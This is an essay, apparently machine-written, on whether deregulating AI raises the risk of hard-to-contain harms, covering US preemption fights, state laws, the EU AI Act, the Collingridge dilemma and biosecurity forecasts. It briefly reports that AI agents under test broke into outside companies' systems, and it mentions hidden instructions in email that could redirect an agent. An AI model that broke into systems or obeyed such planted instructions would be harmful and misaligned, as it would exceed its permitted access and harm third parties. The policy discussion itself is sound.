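# Does deregulating AI development raise or lower the risk of harms that are hard to contain?

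## What deregulating AI means and when a harm is hard to contain

Deregulating artificial intelligence (AI) means that a government removes, blocks or declines to make rules for the companies that build and sell AI systems. The United States federal government has pursued this as declared policy since January 2025. Since then, several American states have written their own rules, and the European Union has begun to enforce one part of its AI Act while postponing another. The question is whether unforeseen harms that are hard to stop become more or less likely when developers face fewer rules.

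Answers fall into three broad groups. The first wants to require developers to have safeguards in place, such as tests, audits, licences or plans, before anyone uses a system outside the laboratory. Many in this group appeal to the precautionary principle, the view that a serious possible harm can justify restriction before anyone has proven it, or to responsible innovation, which means developing a technology while continually looking ahead, examining one's own work, involving the public and being ready to change course. The second group defends permissionless innovation, in which people may by default try new technology without prior approval, and society deals with harms as they appear. The third group cares less about the moment of release. It wants resilience, which is society's capacity to withstand, respond to and recover from harm whatever its source, together with liability, which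 makes whoever causes damage pay for it. Liability is one way to make those who decide to take a risk bear costs that would otherwise fall on other people, which economists call externalities.

Most of the debate concerns frontier developers, the companies that train models at or near the highest current level of capability. In this debate, a rule is a duty that a public authority can enforce. This excludes company safety policies and the voluntary accord that AI executives signed at the White House in September 2026.

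### Three things that people call deregulation

A government can repeal a rule that already binds someone. President Trump did this in January 2025, when he revoked the executive order on AI that Joe Biden had signed in 2023.

Deregulating AI can also mean blocking or delaying a rule that another authority has made. In the United States, this usually happens through preemption, in which federal law overrides state law. Congress can preempt state law by passing a statute, but whether a president or an agency can do so without one is still legally disputed.

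A government can also deregulate by declining to make a rule in the first place. For example, the White House's *National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026) recommends that Congress "not create any new federal rulemaking body to regulate AI" and rely on existing agencies and industry-led standards.

Repealing a rule, declining to adopt one and blocking one have different immediate effects. Repeal ends a duty that companies were carrying out. Declining to act leaves companies' duties unchanged, although the lack of a rule may matter more each year as the technology advances. Blocking a rule ends a duty if the rule had already taken effect, and otherwise leaves duties as they were.

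The kind of rule matters as much as what is done to it. Safety rules aim to prevent or limit injury, for example by requiring a test or an incident report. Economic rules govern prices, market entry and who gets paid. Procedural rules set permits, forms and timetables. The White House framework covers all three. It calls for faster federal permits for power generation at data centres, which is a procedural change. It suggests that artists and publishers might bargain collectively with AI companies over licences, which is an economic one. It also recommends that states should not regulate AI development at all, which would remove state safety rules for developers. Yet it proposes new duties too, including age checks and features that reduce the risk of self-harm and sexual exploitation on services that children are likely to use. Counting the rules gained or lost is therefore a poor way to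 judge risk, because deregulation can mean either a faster permit for a gas turbine or the loss of a duty to report accidents.

### Emergent harm and the limits of containment

An emergent harm is one that nobody designed or predicted. It can come from a new capability, as when developers train a model to write software and later discover that the same skill lets it find security holes in other people's programs. A tester who checked only the quality of the model's code would miss this.

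A harm that is hard to contain can also come from many systems interacting. In 2011, two booksellers on Amazon let software set their prices for the same out-of-print biology book. One seller's program set its price at about 0.998 times the rival's, and the rival's program set its price at about 1.27 times the first seller's. Each full round raised both prices by roughly 27%, and the book passed $23 million before anyone stepped in. Neither program had malfunctioned. Each followed a rule that made sense to its owner, and the problem came from how the two rules interacted.

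The remaining source of hard-to-contain harm is large-scale use. Suppose a model for screening job applications has a slight, unexplained bias against people with gaps in their employment. At one firm, a few applicants would miss out on an interview. If most large employers buy the same model, the same people are rejected everywhere and shut out of the labour market.

An emergent harm is not necessarily serious. The booksellers could fix the problem just by typing in a new price. Once a harm has begun, containing it means detecting it, stopping its spread and repairing the damage. Four features make this difficult.

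Late detection gives the damage time to build. In the hiring example, rejected applicants never learn why they failed, and no single employer sees the pattern. Each day of delay does more damage when a harm spreads fast. A harm that doubles every three days is about 1.6 times as large after two days and 32 times as large after 15. Late detection and fast spread multiply each other's effects, so a harm with only one of them can still be manageable.

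Another feature is the existence of copies that nobody can recall. When a company runs a model on its own computers, it can alter the model or switch it off. With an open-weight model, the developer publishes the trained parameters, so anyone can copy and run them, and a later correction reaches only those who choose to install it. The last feature is irreversible harm, which is damage that people cannot undo without unacceptable sacrifice. For example, nobody can make a leaked medical record secret again or bring back the dead, whereas a bank can reverse a mistaken payment.

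These features should be considered separately because different rules affect different ones. A duty to report incidents can shorten the delay before others learn of a problem, but it can't retrieve published parameters. Only a decision made before publication can keep parameters from spreading.

### The Collingridge dilemma

This timing problem is known as the Collingridge dilemma, after David Collingridge, who described it in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). Early in a technology's life, people can change it easily but do not yet know what it will do. By the time they know, firms, habits and infrastructure have grown up around it, and changing it has become slow and expensive.

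Both sides of the deregulation dispute can use the dilemma to support their position. Advocates of precaution stress the power problem. They argue that if technologies become harder to control over time, governments should act while they still can. They can cite the Rio Declaration of 1992, under which a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible environmental damage. Advocates of experiment stress the information problem, since legislators who act early are guessing at a technology's effects. Adam Thierer, a policy analyst who defends permissionless innovation, objected in 2018 that the dilemma presupposes its own solution, preemptive control of young technologies.

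In later work, Collingridge himself drew a less partisan lesson and argued for intelligent trial and error, which means keeping decisions decentralised, proceeding in small steps, building technologies that people can still alter, and arranging for mistakes to come early and do little damage. This approach supports experimentation only where errors can be corrected, so it counts against any technology, or way of releasing one, that makes them permanent.

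How soon an AI model becomes hard to control depends on how it is released. A model that the developer hosts becomes harder to control gradually, as customers build their businesses on it. With an open-weight model, the developer gives up control on the day of publication, before wide use has shown what the model can do. By the time someone discovers a danger, it may be too late to remove it.

### How a rule can change the risk

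Rules for developers can affect risk by three routes: the pace of development, the care that developers take at each step, and the ability of anyone to see trouble and stop it. A simple expression shows how these combine. Let *n* be the number of risky steps that developers take in a year, such as training a more capable model or releasing it to a new group of users. Let *p* be the chance that a step goes wrong, and *L* the average damage when it does. The expected harm per year is then

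*H* = *n* × *p* × *L*.

The pace of development affects *n*, care affects *p*, and the ability to detect and stop trouble affects *L*. Even if regulation slows progress by reducing *n*, it does not follow that deregulation lowers the overall risk, *H*. If lighter rules let developers take 20% more steps a year, and *p* and *L* stay the same, expected harm also rises by 20%. It falls only if the product of *p* and *L* drops by more than a sixth.

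Developers and users learn about a technology's dangers partly by scaling it up, or learning by doing, so extra steps could teach them enough to lower *p*. They also learn by waiting, as time passes and research continues while the technology stays at its present scale. How much AI offers of each kind of learning is an empirical question that the expression cannot settle. The expression also leaves out that a slower pace postpones harm but may not prevent it if developers eventually take the same steps, and that an average is of little use for judging a disaster that can happen only once.

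A rule may work through one route and barely affect the others. Utah's HB 286, a 2026 bill, is an example. According to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026), the bill covered any developer that uses more than 10^26 computing operations to train a model, and it placed the most requirements on companies that earn $500 million or more a year. Those companies would have had to publish a safety plan, which bears on care. Safety incidents would have had to be reported to a state office within 15 days, and whistleblowers would have gained a right to sue. Both provisions bear on the ability to see trouble. None of these provisions capped the size of a model or required a licence to train one. Compliance takes staff and time, so the bill might have affected the pace of development, but only as a side effect.

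Of the three routes, Congress is now most active on visibility. In a year when AI agents under test broke into outside companies' systems, House Democratic committee leaders asked five frontier companies to report misalignment and safety incidents to Congress within 48 hours of detecting them, according to the National Law Review. The difference between 48 hours and 15 days matters a lot when a harm spreads fast, but neither deadline helps if the developer hasn't noticed the harm.

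### Rules removed, blocked or delayed

The clearest repeal came in January 2025, when Trump revoked Biden's 2023 executive order, which had required developers of the largest models to report safety test results to the federal government. A further order that month required agencies to review, suspend, rescind or revise whatever they had done under Biden's order. In *The Federal Trade Commission's Current Approach to AI Regulation*, Anthony DiResta, a consumer protection lawyer, recounted that the administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 directed the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) to reconsider past investigations and orders that unduly burdened AI innovation. The FTC then set aside its order against Rytr, which makes an AI writing tool. This also removed an existing restriction, though it had applied to only one company.

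After that, the main effort went into blocking state AI laws. In Executive Order 14365, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025), dated December 11, 2025, Trump gave three grounds for doing so: fifty different regimes burden companies, especially start-ups; some state laws may force models to give false answers; and some states regulate beyond their borders. He told the attorney general to set up a task force solely to challenge state AI laws in court. He told the commerce secretary to list "onerous" state laws and withhold certain federal broadband funds from states with those laws. He also told other agencies to consider attaching similar conditions to their grants, and the Federal Communications Commission to consider a national disclosure standard that would override conflicting state standards.

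None of these steps cancels a state law, which only a court, Congress or the state's own legislature can do. The order instead puts pressure on state legislatures, especially the most active ones. The Markup's *State AI regulation is in the crosshairs of Trump executive order* (2025) reported that California had enacted more AI rules than any other state since 2016.

The White House framework followed on March 20, 2026, and remains a recommendation. It would let states keep their generally applicable laws, their zoning powers and control over their own use of AI, but bar them from regulating AI development or penalising a developer when a third party uses its model to break the law. If Congress also followed the advice against creating a new federal rulemaking body, the training of general-purpose models would have no dedicated regulator, unless Congress wrote the duties into the statute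 itself.

Trump had asked the FTC for a policy statement within 90 days, but the commission missed that deadline, voting 2 to 0 to publish a draft on July 1, 2026. Under the draft's theory, a company deceives consumers if it secretly steers its model's answers towards an ideological goal, so a state law that requires this conflicts with federal law. In its notice, the FTC (2026) named Colorado's AI Act as one that "appears to coerce companies" in this way. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF, 2026), a digital-rights group, replied that the commission has no authority to preempt state AI laws that Congress has not displaced, and that the statement would violate the First Amendment by making a federal agency the judge of accurate speech. Comments closed on July 31. The commission had neither adopted a final version nor given a date for one when the trade publication PYMNTS covered the proposal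 in *The FTC Is Coming for AI's Honesty Problem*.

Colorado had already replaced its law by the time of the FTC's vote. The 2024 act was the first comprehensive AI statute in the country. It required developers and users of "high-risk" systems to prevent algorithmic discrimination, meaning unjustified differences in how a system treats protected groups. Elon Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department challenged the act, and on April 27, 2026 a federal court temporarily blocked its enforcement (Scace, 2026, *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law*). Governor Jared Polis signed the replacement on May 14, before any court had decided the merits. As a result, the 2024 act, which was due to start on June 30, will never take effect, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster (2026).

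The replacement is narrower. The Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026) defines the technology it covers as technology that processes personal data and produces outputs such as scores, rankings or recommendations. The law applies only where those outputs feed into "consequential" decisions about people. DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026) confirms that the duty to prevent discrimination is gone. Duties of notice and documentation remain, along with some consumer rights. The law takes effect on January 1, 2027, unless xAI's lawsuit delays it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026). The change matters for harms of scale like the hiring example, but it has little bearing on frontier models that escape control, which the 2024 act did not address.

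On February 12, 2026, the White House wrote to the majority leader of the Utah Senate that it was "categorically opposed" to HB 286 and considered the bill "unfixable". A state House committee had backed the bill without a dissenting vote, but it died in the Senate. Its author, Republican Doug Fiefia, plans to reintroduce it.

The EU has loosened its regulation of AI by delaying some of its rules. Its Digital Omnibus on AI, in force since July 2026, postpones the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems to December 2027 for uses such as hiring, and to August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

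### Rules added

California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, has applied since January 2026. It requires large frontier developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and report critical safety incidents to the state, and it protects employee whistleblowers. Under SB 813, which California senator Jerry McNerney introduced in 2025, state-approved private bodies would examine developers' risk controls. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, imposes duties similar to SB 53's and sets a 72-hour deadline for incident reports. Illinois has SB 315. Connecticut's governor signed a broad AI law, SB 5, in 2026, although the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a technology trade group, had asked him to veto it.

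States are more active on AI than this handful suggests. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that the CCIA counted 1,134 state AI bills in 2025, of which 131 became law. Most of these have nothing to do with frontier models. Nearly nine in ten of the bills did not become law, in a year when federal preemption was still only a proposal.

In the EU, the AI Act's duties for providers of general-purpose models, the kind behind chatbots, have applied since August 2025. The European Commission has been able to enforce them with fines since August 2026. But the EU has relaxed the timetable for its rules on riskier uses of these models.

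### Rules in contest

Congress has tried several times to preempt state AI laws and failed. In 2025 Republicans put a ten-year moratorium on those laws into a budget bill, but on July 1 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. Quinlan (2025) reported in *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* that Republican lawmakers were circulating preemption language again that November. The executive order followed a failed attempt to attach such language to the annual defence bill, which SiliconANGLE reported in *White House releases AI policy framework focused on state regulations, power generation* (2026).

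The Great American AI Act, a bipartisan House draft of June 2026, would have frozen state laws for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). More than 200 state legislators signed a letter against the freeze. On July 23, the draft's sponsors, California Republican Jay Obernolte and Massachusetts Democrat Lori Trahan, introduced a narrower bill based on it (Baeza Garcia, *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*, 2026).

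The FRONTIER Act would require risk-management frameworks, independent audits, incident reporting and continuing assessments, tiered by the developer's size, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Section 9(b) would also forbid states to place new substantive obligations on developers in risk transparency, auditing and incident reporting. Whether the bill counts as deregulation depends on whether the federal duties turn out stronger or weaker than the state duties they displace, and that comparison is hard to make for future state laws that nobody has drafted yet.

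The November 2026 elections changed the terms of the preemption debate by giving Democrats at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). On November 19, Trahan published an outline that turns Section 9(b) into "floor preemption". A floor overrides state laws that protect less than the federal one but leaves more protective ones in place, whereas a ceiling would override both. The roundup, citing Politico, adds that her version would widen incident reporting and require disclosure and audits when developers use AI systems to help build new models, and that Obernolte has not agreed to the changes. Trahan has not released the full text. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) raises the difficult practical question of who would decide, under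 any such floor, whether a state law protects more than the federal one.

The positions are closer than the votes suggest. At a panel on December 1, Fiefia was willing to leave catastrophic risks that cross state lines to the federal government, while objecting that "three years is a lifetime in AI". Matt Schruers, who heads the CCIA, said the real goal was a harmonised national approach, not preemption for its own sake (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). A statute may still be years away, because Trump keeps his veto until January 2029 and most bills need 60 votes in the Senate.

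### Prevention more than repeal

Sorting the measures by whether their target was in force gives a lopsided result.

| Measure | Act | Was the target in force? |
|---|---|---|
| Biden's order revoked, January 2025 | Repeal | Yes, since October 2023 |
| FTC order against Rytr set aside | Repeal | Yes, for one company |
| Executive Order 14365, December 2025 | Blocking | Some state laws were, others had not started |
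| White House letter on Utah's HB 286, February 2026 | Opposing a new rule | No, it was a bill |
| White House framework, March 2026 | Blocking and declining, as advice to Congress | Mixed; no law has resulted |
| Colorado's replacement law, May 2026 | Repeal in form | No, the start date was under seven weeks away |
| FTC draft statement, July 2026 | Blocking, not final | No, for the one law that the FTC's notice named |

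Much of what Americans call AI deregulation has prevented new rules rather than repealed existing ones, so there is no clean before-and-after comparison. The closest is the revocation of Biden's order in January 2025, but the order stood for less than 15 months, and the models changed enormously during and after that time. Comparing the number of AI accidents before and after the revocation would mostly measure how much more capable and widely used the systems had become. Comparing states does not solve this problem, because a developer typically trains a model once and sells it everywhere, so people in Utah use systems whose developers are subject to California's SB 53. Rules can also change companies' conduct before they take effect, or while their survival is in doubt. The National Law Review, for example, advises companies not to pause their state compliance programmes in the hope of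 preemption.

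## The case that safeguards before release lower the risk

There is no clean before-and-after comparison, so people who want early safeguards argue from incentives and timing, supported by experience with other technologies and expert forecasts. Much of their vocabulary comes from responsible innovation, a framework British researchers developed around a planned climate experiment that did not go ahead.

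### The balloon test

In 2010 three British research councils funded SPICE (Stratospheric Particle Injection for Climate Engineering). Its researchers wanted to know whether they could deliver enough sulphate particles to the upper atmosphere to cool the planet, as volcanic eruptions do. They proposed to test a delivery system at one-twentieth scale, with a tethered balloon holding up a one-kilometre hose that would have sprayed a small amount of water. According to the University of Durham's *Governing science and technology responsibly*, written for a national assessment of research, the test mattered mainly as a symbol, because it would have been Britain's first field trial of a technology that might one day dim sunlight.

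The councils made funding for the test conditional on a stage gate, a checkpoint the team had to pass before going further. One of its five criteria concerned what the team would do if the equipment malfunctioned. The others concerned the purposes of the research and what it might lead to. In June 2011 a panel led by Phil Macnaghten, a Durham researcher, asked for more work on three of the five: a plan for informing public debate, a review of the risks and uncertainties of dimming sunlight, and wider consultation. That September the team announced that it would run the test within months. Fifty campaign groups signed a letter demanding cancellation, and the main funding council postponed the test so that the team could do the extra work. After further talks, the experiment was cancelled in May 2012.

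Durham University credits the framework with this result, but it had an interest in showing that its research had changed something. Its own chronology also includes the letter and three months of heated media debate, so the stage gate may have been only one of several causes.

In *Developing a framework of responsible innovation* (2013), Stilgoe, Owen and Macnaghten used the case to work out four dimensions of responsible innovation: anticipation, reflexivity, inclusion and responsiveness. They argued that the framework applies well beyond the research councils they designed it for.

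### What the four dimensions would require of an AI developer

Anticipation means thinking systematically about consequences, including unintended ones. Before releasing an AI agent that reads and answers its customers' email, a company would have to work out what happens when a stranger's message contains hidden instructions to the agent, or when two such agents answer each other all night.

Inclusion means giving outsiders a say while the design can still change. These outsiders might include security researchers and the people who will receive the agent's messages without having chosen to deal with a machine.

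Reflexivity means that developers examine their own assumptions and motives. They ask, for example, whether to build a system "simply because we can", in the words of *Responsible Innovation and Responsible AI in an Era of Accelerated AI Development* (2025), a report from Arizona State University's Future of Being Human initiative. An OpenAI research tool drafted the report, and Andrew Maynard, the initiative's director, edited it.

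Responsiveness is the capacity to change course. Without it, foresight and consultation don't affect what the company does. The company would decide in advance which test results would delay the release, keep the ability to switch the agent off, and give someone the authority to do so.

Maynard's criticism of permissionless innovation concerns speed. ASU News' *Professor argues for risk-innovation framework in responsible AI advancement* (2024) reports that he asked at a seminar what happens when harms emerge much faster than people can innovate their way out of them. Dealing with harms as they appear depends on responding fast enough. Maynard also spoke of "orphan risks", such as unintended consequences and organisational failures, which nobody takes up because they are too complex. In the ASU Future of Being Human initiative's *AI and the lure of permissionless innovation*, he warned against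 removing "the guardrails of responsibility" from AI.

He wants to steer the technology with "agile regulation" that keeps up with the industry and adapts as regulators learn. He does not want to halt it, and thinks doing so is impossible. Advocates of precaution often complain that their opponents ignore the difference between steering and halting. Rosner and Bakir, in *Hostile Discourse in AI Governing Philosophies*, accused some American and British policymakers of presenting precaution as Luddism.

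### The argument in premises

The legal scholar Noam Kolt gives a fuller account of why developers would take too little care, in *Algorithmic Black Swans*. A black swan, in Nassim Taleb's phrase, is an event with extreme effects that is hard to predict and easy to explain afterwards. Put together with the Collingridge dilemma, the case for early duties runs as follows:

1. Developers do not bear the full cost of failure.
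2. Markets cannot price a harm that nobody has seen.
3. Correcting a technology costs more once it is entrenched.
4. Early duties produce information and keep options open while correction is still cheap.

If all four hold, early duties lower the expected harm.

Kolt uses AI coding tools to illustrate who bears the losses when AI causes harm. Such a tool can introduce security holes into a program. The programmers who use it get worse software, but the heaviest losses fall on the people who later use that software, who may never have heard of the tool. They will struggle to trace the damage to the tool's maker. Each may lose too little to justify a lawsuit, even if the total is enormous and possibly more than any company or insurer can pay. Kolt compares this to carbon emissions. Competition between laboratories adds to the pressure to spend less on safety.

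Prices do not correct the problem, because buyers will pay extra for safety only if they can recognise it. Kolt points out that software engineers may be unable to judge how secure AI-generated code is. The problem is worse for emergent harms, because insurers and buyers have no record of past losses to consult. Even developers can be surprised by what their models can do. OpenAI trained the language model GPT-3 to produce English text, and it turned out to be able to write programs.

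A Financial Times column, which The Irish Times republished in September 2026 as *‘I told you so’ will be too late*, argued that slowing down is rational when risks are unknown, perhaps huge and also hard to contain. Unknown risk alone would justify very little, because every new product carries some. The argument also depends on the possibility of great and lasting damage.

A few general-purpose AI models are entrenched because many companies build their products on them, so even a minor defect in one model can pass into all the products that depend on it.

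An invented example shows how the premises work together. Suppose there is a 5% chance that a new model has a certain serious flaw, and a $2 million test would catch the flaw half the time. Repairing it before release costs $1 million. After release, damage and repair together cost $200 million. On average, the test then saves

0.05 × 0.5 × ($200 million − $1 million) ≈ $5 million,

which is well above its price. But if the developer would pay only a tenth of the later bill, its own average saving is about $0.5 million, and it has a financial reason to skip the test. Now suppose that the flaw is easier to deal with after release and the later bill comes to only $50 million. The average saving drops to about $1.2 million, and the test is not worth its price even to society as a whole.

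The main reason to act before release is therefore entrenchment, because problems become harder to correct as time passes. If the only problem were that developers don't bear the losses from their failures, a government could wait for the damage and then make them pay. If it were only that harms go unseen, regulators would miss them just as the market does. This argument is strong for an open-weight model or a model that thousands of other products depend on, but much weaker for a new chatbot feature that the company can withdraw overnight, so it would be hard to use it to defend a single set of duties for every AI product.

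The claim that early duties produce information also needs checking case by case. A test is useful if its result can change a decision, whereas filling in a form that nobody reads only takes up time.

### From voluntary practice to law

Responsible innovation began as a way of working that researchers can adopt without a statute. Britain's Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council summarized it as four activities (anticipate, reflect, engage, act) and started applying it across a research portfolio worth about £800 million a year. The council had leverage over SPICE because it funded the project.

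A frontier developer has no such funder. Its investors and customers may care about safety, but they also want the next product. The ASU Future of Being Human initiative's report concludes that responsible innovation is not enough on its own, because its methods assume time to deliberate and a willingness to share information, and competition reduces both. It cites technology firms that cut their ethics teams, and a 2023 open letter in which more than 1,000 experts called without success for a pause in large-scale training. The leading laboratories have written policies for slowing down when a model reaches dangerous capabilities, but they enforce those policies themselves. The report's proposed remedies include licences for training runs above a certain size, an international inspectorate like the one for nuclear energy, and protection for whistleblowers.

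Some people inside the industry now support slowing down too, including Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, who called in September 2026 for developers to pace their work. The Financial Times column considered whether executives who make such calls may want relief from a costly race, a cartel or a way to forestall outside regulation. For supporters of legislation, the executives' sincerity matters less than it seems, because a statute would also bind companies whose executives change their minds and rivals that never agreed to slow down.

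Part of Kolt's case for law was that existing proposals missed the largest dangers. When he wrote, the EU's AI Act was still a draft, and he identified three gaps in European and American plans: accidents with general-purpose models, the spread and misuse of AI tools, and slow damage to social and political institutions. The EU's duties for general-purpose models and California's SB 53 have since narrowed the first gap, but neither does much about the slow damage to institutions.

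### A forecast of biological risk

The most direct numerical support comes from a 2025 study of whether language models could help someone cause an epidemic, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*. The researchers surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters, people with a strong record in forecasting tournaments. Each estimated the chance that humans would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028, then revised the estimate under various assumptions about what AI could do and which safeguards were in place.

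The median expert put the risk at 0.3% a year without any of the assumed AI capabilities. The estimate rose to 1.25% in a scenario where AI enabled half of all non-experts to synthesise influenza virus, and fell to 0.4% when the same scenario included safeguards.

| Expert median, influenza scenario | Risk in 2028 | Odds |
|---|---|---|
| No assumed AI capability | 0.3% | 1 in 333 |
| AI helps half of non-experts, no added safeguards | 1.25% | 1 in 80 |
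| Same capability, with safeguards | 0.4% | 1 in 250 |

On these figures, safeguards remove about nine-tenths of the added risk. Since such an epidemic would kill at least 100,000 people, the difference of 0.85 percentage points is at least 850 expected deaths a year.

However, the safeguards were combined. Frontier models had to stay proprietary, with their parameters unpublished, and developers had to make it harder for users to trick the models into giving forbidden answers. Companies that make DNA to order also had to screen their customers and orders. This screening is the duty of a different industry and would help against an attacker who never used AI. The 0.4% figure therefore supports the combination but does not show what rules for AI developers would achieve alone. It also concerns a danger that specialists already had in mind, so it is little evidence about harms that nobody has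 imagined.

Expert judgement also has limits. No one can check a forecast of 0.3% against one year's outcome. Some participants came from AI-biosecurity workshops and think tanks, which probably attract people who already take the danger seriously, although the superforecasters gave similar answers. The experts also underestimated how fast AI was improving. They put the yearly risk at 1.5% if a model matched a top team of virologists at troubleshooting laboratory experiments. The median respondent expected models to reach that level after 2030, but *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, the study's summary, reports that they had already done so.

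However, most forecasters slightly lowered their estimates of the risk of a major outbreak in 2028 after seeing the results of a later randomised trial. The research group Active Site ran the trial in 2025 to measure how much language models improve people's laboratory skills. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports these revised estimates and finds that superforecasters predicted the trial's results more accurately than biosecurity and virology experts did. The forecasters also judged that a fivefold improvement in skill in a future trial would correspond to only a doubling of the risk.

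*The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) found research on the subject immature and often speculative. The 2025 forecasts are better than a guess because they break the question into stated conditions, but they record what informed people believe, and nobody has observed the safeguards preventing an epidemic.

### Whether the framework is too vague to enforce

Critics say that companies cannot comply with responsible innovation because it is a philosophy. Stilgoe and his co-authors defined it as "collective stewardship of science and innovation in the present" (quoted in Murphy, Parry and Walls, 2016), which no inspector could enforce. Owen, Stilgoe and colleagues, who support the idea, admitted in *A Framework for Responsible Innovation* that it "lacks definition and clarity, both in concept and practice".

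Reason's *The Luddites' Veto* also makes the more serious complaint that some supporters of responsible innovation want to go beyond the precautionary principle's concern with injury to health and the environment and consider a technology's effects on values, morals and social relations. An innovator might then have to show that a product will not disturb a society's moral outlook, and hardly any important technology could meet that test.

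Advocates can reply that the framework is a source of duties and was not meant to be the text of a law. The SPICE funders turned it into five criteria and a panel. Legislators can do the same for AI, though their success will vary.

| Dimension | A duty that an inspector could check | What the check would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Anticipation | Risk assessment and test results before release | Dangers that nobody thought to test for |
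| Inclusion | Consultation, with published replies to objections | Whether the objections had any influence |
| Reflexivity | A written account of purposes and assumptions | Whether the developers believe it |
| Responsiveness | Incident reports and a rehearsed shutdown | Copies outside the developer's control |

Reflexivity translates least well into law. Since 2020 NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, has required researchers to describe the wider impact of their work. Kolt cites an interview study which found that the requirement did little to filter out harmful papers and mainly led researchers to change what they wrote. Anticipation and responsiveness translate much better, and SB 53 is strongest on these two because it requires developers to publish a risk framework and report incidents.

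The complaint about values is harder to answer, and SPICE illustrates it. The test would have sprayed water, and only one of the five criteria concerned a malfunction. The early duty produced some information, but it also prevented engineers from learning whatever the test would have shown. Supporters would say that the public had a right to discuss sun-dimming before anyone built the equipment. That is a reasonable view about democracy, but it doesn't address whether early duties make accidents less likely. A law confined to physical, financial and security harms would keep most of the safety argument and avoid most of this objection.

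### Preparing for harms that nobody foresaw

Monitoring and readiness to change course do not depend on predicting a harm. This is the best reply to the objection that a duty to predict emergent harms looks futile if they are by definition harms that nobody predicted. Either bookseller in the Amazon episode could have prevented the runaway price by setting a ceiling, without knowing how the two programs would interact. Similarly, a developer can guard against many kinds of failure by releasing an agent to a thousand users before a million, keeping records of what it does and rehearsing switching it off.

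Kolt's proposals follow the same reasoning, which he takes from public health, finance and climate policy. He wants regulators to make anticipating large-scale harm one of their aims, and to combine several kinds of rule that are unlikely to fail for the same reason. He also wants them to prefer rules they can scale up quickly, keep experimenting with new ones, and give extra weight to the worst outcomes when comparing costs and benefits.

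The reply holds only where someone can see the harm and can still act on it. In the hiring example, the bias would go unnoticed in a staged release unless someone pooled the results across employers. The developer of an open-weight model cannot withdraw it after publication, so safety depends more on testing beforehand, and how much testing can reveal is disputed.

### Known weaknesses of risk regulation

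Margot Kaminski, a law professor who favours stronger rules, has described how early duties can go wrong even where legislators adopt them. In *The Developing Law of AI* (2023), a paper for the legal publication Lawfare, she observed that governments were governing AI mainly through risk regulation, in which society accepts a technology for its benefits and an expert agency tries to limit its dangers. For AI, this had mostly meant a light-touch version in which companies assess and reduce their own risks.

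Other fields have shown what she calls its "policy baggage". Regulators concentrate on what they can measure. An agency regulating facial recognition will tend to reduce the error rate and neglect the effect of constant surveillance, which a more accurate system may make worse. Technical decisions also hide judgements about values, as when experts choose one mathematical definition of fairness over another and the public never hears there was a choice.

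The problem most relevant to emergent harm is that regulators find it hard to admit what they do not know. Kaminski recounts how American officials assumed that buried solid nuclear waste would stay put, although they knew they could not be sure. The rock at the site turned out to have fractures that let water through, and water can carry plutonium. An AI safety assessment could fail in the same way if an agency treated the absence of a known danger as evidence of safety. The developer would then proceed with more confidence than the evidence justified, so requiring an assessment before release could leave the risk unchanged or even raise it.

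Kaminski also thinks that AI risk regulation leaves too little room for lawsuits, which compensate injured people and can reveal internal company documents that regulators missed. She would add bans on some uses, fail-safe modes, monitoring after release and conditional licences to the usual impact assessments. The most demanding idea she discusses is Gianclaudio Malgieri and Frank Pasquale's proposal of "unlawfulness by default" for certain AI systems, which would require a developer to demonstrate that such a system is not harmful before using it. This would shift the burden of uncertainty from the public to the company, and would delay useful systems along with dangerous ones.

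## The case that regulation slows progress and can raise risk

Thierer (2014) argues in *Permissionless Innovation* that inventors should generally not need officials' approval before they develop and release something new. In his view, anyone who wants to restrict an invention in advance must make a compelling case that it will do serious harm.

Defenders of this position argue that regulation deprives society of benefits and that it leaves people in more danger. Someone can accept the first claim and still reject the second.

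### The cost claim

Thierer's leading example of lost benefits is the internet. Commercial use was illegal until 1989, and a 1982 handbook at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology warned students against sending commercial email over ARPAnet, the internet's predecessor. Web browsers, search engines and online shops spread after the ban ended. During the ban, nobody could count the benefits they were missing. Thierer therefore thinks that policymakers neglect opportunity costs, the benefits people give up by choosing one course over another. In the revised edition of *Permissionless Innovation* (Mercatus Center, 2016), he also cites medicine, quoting a venture capitalist who had never backed a company that needed Food and Drug Administration approval.

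Reason's *Democrats and Republicans Both Want To Regulate AI* (2026) criticises a bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal that would require developers to give the Energy Department detailed information about frontier models before release. The department could nationalise the technology if it judged certain dangers likely enough. The article argues that fewer people will try to advance the frontier if the government can take over any company whose product is too good.

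The libertarian Cato Institute has taken a milder position this year. In *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain*, Londoño (2026) called a patchwork of rules "costly, confusing, and self-defeating", but thought a single federal framework could help consumers and industry if it overrode state law. In *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, written after the November elections, Londoño (2026) again favoured a light-touch federal law over none.

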